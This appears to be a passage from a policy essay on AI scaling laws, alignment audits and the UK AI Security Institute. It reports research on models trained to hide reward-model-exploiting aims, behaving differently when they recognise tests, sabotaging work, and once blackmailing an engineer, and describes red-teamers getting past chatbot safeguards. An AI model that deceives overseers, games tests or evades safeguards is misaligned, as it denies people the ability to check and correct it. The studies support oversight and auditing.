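That estimate turned out well, which suggests that the worst case is not the usual one. Still, nobody could be sure until DeepMind had trained the model. In a similar warning about their own work, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. At least one had to fail by then, but they couldn't tell exactly where.

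### Average error and particular abilities

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only average error. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth without indicating which technologies will appear.

For Gopher and Chinchilla as DeepMind trained them, the corrected formula gives errors of 2.00 and 1.97, a difference of little more than 1%. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. In college physics the score rose from 34% to 46%, but in college mathematics it fell from 37% to 32%. Some subjects have few questions, so a fall of a few points may be chance. But DeepMind could not have used the formula to predict a large gain in physics and none in mathematics.

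The abilities that worry governments, such as helping someone culture a virus or break into a computer network, also can't be predicted from N and D. Developers may well be able to predict some test scores from smaller models, but they need a separate curve for each test, and extrapolating those curves has the same problems. To find out what a new model can do, someone has to test it once it exists. The company that fitted the scaling law has a head start because it has the model first, not because it can use the law to predict the model's abilities.

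### Research by trial runs

Companies use small training runs to choose a model's design and data as well as its size. As Mlodozeniec and Frei describe the process, researchers choose a design, training settings and a mixture of data, and then train a "ladder" of models of increasing size. They measure each model's error, fit a curve and extend it to the size they want. They can then repeat this for a rival design or data mixture and see which has the lower predicted error at that size. Mlodozeniec and Frei, who works at Google DeepMind, write that such forecasts shape decisions about model design and computing budgets at the frontier.

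Porian and colleagues give a detailed example of one of these searches. They wanted to know how much text a model should process before each adjustment of its weights, and how large the adjustments should be. They tried many combinations on models of 5 million to 108 million parameters and fitted curves to the best ones. Then they checked the predictions on a model of 220 million parameters before using them on larger models. At first, small batches of text gave poor results because the researchers had left a third setting, which controls how strongly the training procedure smooths out random variation, at its usual value. Raising it solved the problem. The search used about as much computing power as the scaling-law experiment it was meant to support.

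The training recipes that companies try to get by hiring each other's staff probably consist largely of results like these, but the results don't automatically transfer. Besiroglu and colleagues report that a 2024 study by DeepSeek found that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* also points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises error for a fixed *training* budget. A company expecting hundreds of millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer costs less to produce. Each developer therefore has to run its own trials.

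### Whether a theory is coming

The form of the Chinchilla formula came from theory. Hoffmann and colleagues reasoned that error has three sources: the unpredictability of text, the limits of a network of a given size, and the limits of training on finite data. The formula has one term for each. For simple cases, theory also suggested values of about one half for α and β, but the measured values were 0.34 and 0.28, so in practice the formula's numbers came from experiments.

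Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Physicists later derived the gas law from the motion of molecules, and Kaplan's team hoped someone would find a similar derivation for neural networks.

Later attempts to explain the scaling laws include work by Eric Michaud and by Blake Bordelon, which Besiroglu and colleagues mention. Michaud's explanation assumes that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the frequency with which skills are needed falls in a regular way from common skills to rare ones, the remaining error falls along a curve like those in the scaling laws. This helps explain the curve's shape, but researchers still have to measure how often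 text requires each skill.

Both men, with 12 others, wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), the most ambitious recent argument for a theory. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would explain training the way physics explains the motion of objects. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can already solve exactly, patterns that recur across very different models, and scaling laws, which they list alongside the empirical laws of Kepler and Boyle. Networks are also unusually easy to study, since a researcher can record every weight at every step and run the experiment again. They therefore think the obstacle is the complexity of the learning process, since nothing about it is hidden.

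Doubts about this programme start from what its supporters concede, which is that developers still train networks by methods found "largely through trial and error", that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago. Decades of earlier theory produced guarantees for simple systems, but these don't explain why large networks work so well. An optimist can reply that theory sometimes follows practice, as thermodynamics followed steam engines and a good theory of flight followed aeroplanes, though these examples don't show how long that will take here.

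I find a different limitation more important for governments.

 

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be a theory of broad averages, and they prioritise accurate predictions of typical behaviour over worst-case guarantees. Regulators, however, worry mostly about rare, harmful behaviour. Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely and predicted the scaling exponents α and β from first principles, it might not explain why one model threatened an engineer with blackmail. Its supporters hope it would at least give interpretability firmer foundations.

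### Regulating without a theory

Simon and colleagues also write that it is difficult to regulate a technology "that we cannot clearly describe". That is reasonable, but medicine clearly shows that regulation can be competent without a theory, contrary to the stronger conclusion people sometimes draw.

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators can approve such a drug because trials show what it does. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 others, chosen at random, take a dummy pill. If 60 people in the first group relapse and 100 in the second, the drug very probably works, whatever the mechanism. Approval depends on this behavioural knowledge, which many doctors and statisticians who had no part in inventing the drug can judge by checking the trial's design and recalculating the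 result.

Knowing how a drug works can still help regulators work out which side effects to look for and which patients are at risk. Without that knowledge, they need more trial evidence and closer monitoring after approval. They also don't accept promising results in animals as a substitute for trials in people. Similarly, a curve fitted to small models might justify training a large one, but it shouldn't replace tests of the finished model.

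The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so a trial that took several years remains relevant for decades. A developer can retrain a model, change its filters or replace it within months, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. A drug also has a stated use and dose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Regulators could partly deal with this by requiring new tests after every major change, but those tests would have to be much faster than drug trials.

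Test awareness is a harder problem. A pill works the same way inside a trial as outside it, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 5% of ordinary conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests out of five, roughly the accuracy that Rost cites, the evaluators will see the behaviour in only 1% of their tests. Running more tests of the same kind would give them a more precise estimate, but it would still be five times too low. They would need tests that the model can't tell from ordinary use, records of how it behaves after release, or evidence from its internal workings.

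## What auditors could find out about a single model

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue an aim and hide it, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed.

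An *alignment audit* is a search for unwanted aims or habits in a model, whereas most evaluations measure abilities or safeguards.

### The blind audit of 2025

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden aim involved *reward models*, programs that grade another model's answers during training. These programs have flaws, so a model can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that help the user. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 flaws and taught Claude about them. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even if it doesn't suit the dish.

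Claude learned about these flaws from made-up documents, and further training then taught it to exploit some of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model also began to exploit flaws that this further training had not covered, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits. The training also penalised it for mentioning the flaws, so it did not disclose them when asked.

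Building the model took months. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on audits like this one.

The auditors' methods included searching the training data for suspicious documents and using *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* says these components led auditors to the documents about reward models, in some cases after a simpler search had failed. In other cases the simpler search worked just as well.

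Another method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught the model to hide its aim when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as a user, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed it.

### What four teams can show

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence about how much. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team also had different members, who may have been less skilled or less lucky.

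A convincing comparison would need many more teams. If the true success rates were 75% for teams with full access and 25% for the others, researchers would need about 15 teams of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics.

The experiment also can't separate the benefit of having the weights from the benefit of having the training data, because the successful teams had both. The data included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. A model could pick up an unwanted aim in ordinary training without anyone having written it down, and auditors would then have no such document to find.

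Still, three separate teams found the aim without being told what it was, so success didn't depend on one exceptionally gifted person or on having planted the aim. This is encouraging for outside checks because it suggests an examiner can learn something important about a model from its developer's materials without knowing, as the developer does, how it came about.

### Repeating the test with AI auditors

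A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Researchers can also give the same agent different tools, which keeps skill roughly constant while access changes.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such an agent, which Anthropic tested on the blind-audit model in 2025. Working alone, the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its first idea. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were essential to success, which supports the original result. But the developers had used the same model while improving the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on a new problem.

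A larger experiment led to a different conclusion about access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model with various tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

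With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool didn't look inside the target model, and none of the tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did as well overall. One of those tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

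Outsiders may still need more than public queries. Public chat services generally don't let customers bypass the chat format, so even the best "outside" tool would often need the company's permission. The advantage also nearly disappeared for the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples rather than documents and had been trained more strongly to conceal it. Anthropic's blind-audit model had learned about the flaws from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to audit.

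The agent's limited skill explains some of the poor results from internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, and that it followed false leads. An internal tool could help a lot when it suited the problem. For one model that opposed AI regulation, a tool that describes internal activity in words raised the success rate from 0% to 88%.

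The value of access also depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They compared three tasks:

- **Measuring unfairness.** The auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings.
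- **Catching a dishonest developer.** The auditor had to say whether a reported answer was the model's real response or its response to some other input. Internal access was decisive.
- **Detecting lies by a language model.** Seeing one internal layer made a big difference, and seeing more layers added little. For types of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on, more access sometimes didn't help at all.

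The first two tasks used small classifiers, not frontier models, and a more skilled auditor might learn more from the same access. But the results show that demanding "full access" is too crude, because a regulator could sometimes accept more queries instead of internal access.

Auditors therefore need both access and expertise. A human team that could only query the model failed the blind audit, while the AI auditor in AuditBench got little from internal tools, which it used badly. A government that hires excellent examiners but gets them only public access may learn much less than it expects.

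### Tracing a model's internal steps

Finding a model's hidden aim is different from explaining how the model produces a particular answer. The best-known attempt to explain individual answers is Anthropic's work on *circuit tracing*, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

A model's individual units are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute that imitates much of the model's calculation with 30 million *features*. A feature often activates for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a diagram of the active features, with arrows showing how strongly one affects another. They remove the weakest connections and group similar features by hand.

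One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude correctly answered "Austin", but it could have memorised the answer without working out which state Dallas is in. The diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using both routes at once.

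The diagram describes the substitute, so the researchers had to check it against the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Both results are good evidence that the model was using an intermediate step about the state.

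Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, it reveals only a small fraction of what the model is doing. For example, it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, and it can't easily show why a feature that should have become active did not. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves, so a regulator can't infer from the one-quarter figure how often the method would explain dangerous behaviour.

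Lindsey and colleagues also traced the blind-audit model. A feature representing the reward models' flaws was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. In one poetry example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the unwanted extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This connects the hidden aim to a particular behaviour, which is more than the auditors needed to establish. But the researchers already knew the aim, which made the right features much easier to find.

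They warn that finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that circuit tracing would detect such an aim a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls only to about 7.7%.

### Reading what a model has not said

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a simpler way to look inside a model. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, turns a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words that it is inclined to say, either immediately or later on. The formula is:

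lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one layer. *J* describes how a small change in those numbers affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 varied texts. The norm step rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging isolates what the activity usually makes the model more likely to say, regardless of the current conversation's topic.

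When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word appeared in the question or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the test. Suppressing that activity sometimes revealed hidden malicious behaviour. This is probably the most useful result for regulators, because it partly gets around the problem of models behaving well only when they detect a test.

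The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from flawed reward models. But auditors would still have to interpret such words, since they can't tell from "fake" alone what is fake or what the model will do about it. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it misses concepts that the vocabulary splits into several parts, and its output for roughly the first third of the model's layers is mostly unreadable.

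Outsiders have been able to check some of this. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers before commenting on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), where they say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. They needed Anthropic's cooperation to contribute, but not the ability to train a language model, which is how Collins and Evans would expect interactional expertise to work. Anyone can also look at the lens's output for some open-source models on a public website, though this can't confirm the findings about Claude.

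Researchers still make only modest claims about how fully they can explain a model. Lindsey and colleagues called circuit tracing a stepping stone and expected to replace it with significantly different methods. The review *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) says the field must solve many problems before it can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. The Jacobian lens reads out some of the concepts a model is using but doesn't reconstruct every step that leads to an answer. That may be enough for an auditor, because even partial information can show where to look next.

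### How much AI auditors can do alone

If AI agents could carry out audits reliably, the shortage of human auditors would matter less. They can already do much of the routine work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test on five versions of Claude, three of which had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or damaging code. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results.

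Bowman classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The human and the agent had the same material, so expertise mattered more than access in this case. The case was also easy because the saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection. Results from one experienced employee judging five models can't show how well other auditors would do.

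Automated audits also tend to look artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored audit conversations on how hard they were to tell apart from real use, with a higher score meaning more realistic. Tests for cheating on coding tasks scored 4.6%. When the researchers gave the AI auditor instructions, tools and code from real use, the score rose to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so the artificial tests had not obviously been misleading in this case. An outside auditor would need the company to hand over such material, and people debating access to weights can easily overlook this need.

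### How many people can do this work

Nobody keeps a register of model auditors or interpretability researchers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27 authors, who all did the work at Anthropic, so 27 is a minimum for that company. According to the personal website *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the whole field has more than 500 researchers, but the site gives no clear source. One count found about 600 full-time technical researchers at AI safety organisations in 2025, twice the estimate for 2022. Many of them work on safety problems other than auditing and interpretability, but the count also leaves out people elsewhere who research these topics part-time.

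A few hundred people worldwide is therefore a reasonable guess, but the true number could be below 200 or close to 1,000. The number also depends on the task, since someone who can test a chatbot for unfair treatment may be unable to trace its internal steps.

These people work at AI companies, specialist firms such as Goodfire and Apollo Research, universities and government testing bodies. Some enter the field through training programmes such as MATS. Anthropic is especially influential. Of AuditBench's 11 authors, five worked there and another five were in its fellowship programme. Most of the audit experiments described here also come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its audits work. But it has published several unflattering results, and others can repeat the AuditBench experiment because the models and code are public.

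More people could probably learn to do this work than now do it. A 2025 survey of 403 machine-learning consultancies estimated that they employed about 1,100 highly technical researchers, with a plausible range from 250 to 3,200. Eight of these firms completed a trial task, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. This is limited evidence, because the eight were a selected group and the trial wasn't an audit of a frontier model.

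### What a regulator can expect to learn

The access an examiner needs depends on what the regulator wants to know.

| Question about a model | What an examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Does it flatter users or treat groups differently in ordinary conversations? | Public access and enough queries |
| What can it do without its safeguards? | A version with the safeguards removed |
| How does it behave inside a company's own systems? | The company's real instructions, tools and code |
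| Did the developer report the model's real answers? | Some of the model's internal activity |
| Did its training material teach it an unwanted aim? | The training data, and preferably the weights |
| Is it free of hidden aims? | Nobody can yet establish this |
| Why did it behave in a particular way? | The weights, but researchers often can't find a full explanation |

Companies resist deep access because it could expose trade secrets or private information, but they can give auditors more than public queries without handing over everything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI letting Apollo Research read the normally hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models at a limited rate. An auditor can do little with a model's weights without the computing power to run it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says auditors need sufficient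 computing power, time and technical support from the company, as well as a clear agreement about what they may examine.

A regulator can also test auditors without being able to do their work. It can commission models with planted faults, mix them with normal ones and see which auditors find the faults and how often they raise false alarms. The results would give outsiders a track record, which is one of the signs Goldman recommends for choosing an expert. Real faults may be harder to find, so a good score would not prove that an auditor can find them all. But an auditor who misses most of the planted faults should not certify a frontier model.

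## How Britain hired AI experts into government

Britain has tried to depend less on the companies' experts by employing its own. In 2023 the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Careers* page, its founders thought that acting responsibly on AI required technical expertise inside government. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express.

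Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is not an independent regulator and its staff ultimately answer to a minister. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, which DSIT's *Performance report* attributes to a stronger focus on national security.

### Money, staff and computers

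DSIT (2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years, to "maintain current operations". That would have been a cut of about 9% even before inflation. But in October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, without specifying the period. Spread equally over the three years to 2029/30, this would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year.

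The Indian Express puts the British government's total backing at £360 million and says the American testing centre will receive about $10 million this year. The British total is larger than the £306 million originally planned for 2025 to 2030, so it presumably includes money from earlier years.

DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It also employs policy and operations staff. If only a few hundred people in the world audit models or study their internal workings, 100 technical staff is a lot for one public body. But many of them work on other subjects, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and how AI persuades people.

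The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputing programme. The institute doesn't own this equipment, but can use it to study models whose weights it has. Computing power doesn't help it study a closed model that the developer won't share.

### How the hiring works

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this. AI researchers are used to something faster. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) gives one week as the normal time from application to starting work. UK AISI asked the Commission for help in 2024, and they worked out the following arrangement:

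1. **The department made a business case.** It argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills.
2. **The Commission used a legal exception.** Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets it exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify this.
3. **It approved a type of appointment.** Under these "class approvals", UK AISI could hire a small number of people within set limits on the kind of role and the method of selection. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews.
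4. **It monitored the results.** The institute reported back regularly, and the Commission then expanded the pilot and allowed the department more exceptions. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations.

An applicant for a technical job sends a CV and a short statement, completes one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and has two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, but applicants for its other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some roles also require security vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher newly arrived from California could therefore start work on some projects but might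 have to wait years to join the most secret ones.

The Commission can check that interviews took place, but it can't easily judge whether the interviewers chose the best candidate. The institute needs experts who can recognise other experts to do that. The first few hires are especially important because they help to choose everyone else. Without open competition, they are also more likely to hire people they already know or who think as they do.

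### Competing with company pay

Job advertisements for technical staff divide pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay, but the advertised government pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. For a researcher with a £50,000 base salary and a £50,000 allowance, the contribution would be £14,485, which is still generous but only about 14.5% of total pay.

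The institute cannot match the companies' pay. If it spent its entire planned annual budget of £60 million on 100 technical staff, leaving nothing for computing, grants or other salaries, each would receive £600,000, or about $800,000 at the exchange rate The Indian Express uses. OpenAI's employees received an average of $1.5 million in shares alone in 2025. Matt Deitke's package at Meta is worth up to $62.5 million a year, more than three-quarters of the institute's planned annual budget.

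Yet the institute has hired over 100 technical people, so pay clearly isn't all that matters to recruits. It offers them early access to models from several competing companies, freedom to publish and no pressure to make a product. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and now leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. His case doesn't show how many others turned the institute down. But a government can realistically hire people like him, who are early in their careers and good at getting past models' safeguards but have never had to build a model.

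Keeping senior people may be harder. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in October 2025 that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, the third person in the post in about a year. Geoffrey Irving has also left his job as chief scientist.

Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI since August 2025, so her departure left two important posts to fill. A country can hire 100 experts and still rely heavily on one or two of them for its most important advice. Leung will continue to advise the government part-time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

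These changes at the top don't show how often ordinary researchers leave. Ilott, for example, left for a more senior job in the same department. But competition for staff is about to increase within government too. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that act without authorisation and will probably try to hire some of the same people.

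### What the staff can do

The Indian Express describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. They first asked for the information in various ways, and the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced detailed instructions.

The testers had to know which tricks tend to defeat safeguards, and somebody had to recognise whether the answer would really help an attacker. They didn't need to know how to train the chatbot, or why one prompt worked after so many had failed. The result shows that experts with a specialised tool can get past the safeguards, but not how easily an ordinary criminal could.

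UK AISI needed a different kind of expertise to test Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. According to The Indian Express, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and published findings six days after the announcement.

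One test simulated a 32-step attack on a network. Evaluators use long simulations because a model that can solve separate puzzles may still fail in a real attack, where it has to retain information it finds and use it later. They run the simulation many times and count how often the model completes it.

Finishing is a demanding standard. A model that must complete 32 steps in order, with only one chance at each, will finish about 19% of its attempts if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time. At 99%, it will finish about 72%. A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real models can often retry a failed step, so their figures would differ, but evaluators still learn more by also recording how far each attempt got.

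A small number of attempts also makes the success rate uncertain. If a model finished 4 out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the range would shrink to roughly 30% to 50%. Ten attempts are enough to prove that a model *can* carry out the whole attack, which may be what a security agency most urgently wants to know, but too few to show whether it is somewhat better than another model. A simulation may also leave out the alarms and security staff that would protect a real network, so a model that succeeds in the test might fail against a real target.

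Security specialists can design and judge such a test. Others can reuse much of the method because the institute has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations. But outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the developer lets them.

### What happens to the findings

UK AISI has no statutory powers. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that the institute neither approves nor bans models. It reports its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond.

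Sometimes this leads to changes. Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Indian Express, and got it to provide hacking tips. He says companies try to fix the problems his team finds, report back and strengthen their systems with its help. This is the testers' own account, and it doesn't establish how well the fixes work. Companies also have their own good reasons to repair a safeguard that fails in six hours. If a finding called for a long delay or an expensive redesign, getting the company to act would be harder, and the institute could only try to persuade it.

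The institute might succeed, since its published results could embarrass a developer or alarm the developer's customers. But the developer could respond by giving the institute less access next time.

### Access that others can withdraw

This access is insecure. In September 2026, De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI hadn't received Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model it had tested in the spring. Anthropic said this was because only certain American organisations could use it.

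Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the British testers until the American government had examined them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American government's official explanation was that it wanted to secure its own systems first.

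The institute kept some of its early access. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that its scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name them all. Narayan also warned, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

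UK AISI could test Mythos in April but couldn't test its successor in September, and nothing suggests that its staff had become less capable in between. Better pay or faster hiring would not have let them test the new model. Ministers have not proposed a frontier AI bill that would require companies to share their models, and even such a law might not work if Washington told American companies to refuse. Britain could then block the sale of an untested model at home, but attackers abroad could still use it against people in Britain.

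Nobody can withdraw access to open-weight models once the weights are public. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even if companies cut off its access to their closed models, the institute could learn a good deal from open ones about which dangerous abilities were becoming widespread. But it would learn this months late, and it would know little about the safeguards on the newest closed models.

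### Are the experts too close to the companies?

Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team. Irving and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Critics of such appointments worry about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. UK AISI isn't a regulator, but it could have the same problem if its closeness to the companies affected what it tested or published.

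Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, reviews the research on capture and distinguishes three ways it can happen.

The most familiar way for companies to influence officials is through money and jobs. An official may go easy on a company because she hopes to work there. Von Knebel reports evidence that regulatory commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of its interests in their last year in office. But he also cites studies in which companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. Both findings can be true, because a strict official may get the offer for her proven competence and may still become more lenient once she is thinking about leaving.

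This research mostly concerns officials who can make binding decisions. A tester at UK AISI doesn't grant licences, so she has less to offer a company in return for a future job, although she could tone down a report or choose an easier test. She could also impress a future employer by finding serious flaws in its model. The career moves of the institute's leaders also don't fit very well with the simple story of officials going easy on companies that might hire them. Ilott stayed in government, Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, and Leung's new part-time post outside government is at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

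A shared outlook is harder to detect. Von Knebel describes officials who see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or become loyal to them through long relationships. These officials may be honest and still ask only the questions that the industry considers sensible. He treats the overrepresentation of industry on advisory panels as a separate problem. For instance, only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists. The group removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, in favour of what industry representatives called a positive vision.

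UK AISI may adopt the AI industry's outlook. It describes itself as a startup inside government and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Staff who have spent years at an AI company may take it for granted that ever more powerful models will be built, and see their job as making each one a little safer. But the institute also employs weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers, who are less likely to share those assumptions. Its work with the intelligence agencies may create a different bias, towards threats to national security and away from harms such as unfair treatment by an employer's software.

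I think control of information is the most serious of the three risks. Companies can overwhelm officials with technical material or show them only the evidence that suits the company. Von Knebel points to Boeing, which lobbied for the right to certify parts of its own work. He argues that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because serious safety problems went undetected.

UK AISI can run its own tests, which puts it in a better position than an official who has only a company's paperwork. But the company still decides which version of the model to provide, when to provide it and which internal records to show. De Zoete credited the institute's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers. An organisation that relies on such trust has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies, even if none of its staff want to work for them or share their outlook.

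Funding can create the same kind of reliance. HM Treasury's October package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is meant to detect and monitor biological threats, not to test the companies' products. But this public lab could receive twice as much in credits from the two companies as in money from the government, and it may struggle to operate without those credits.

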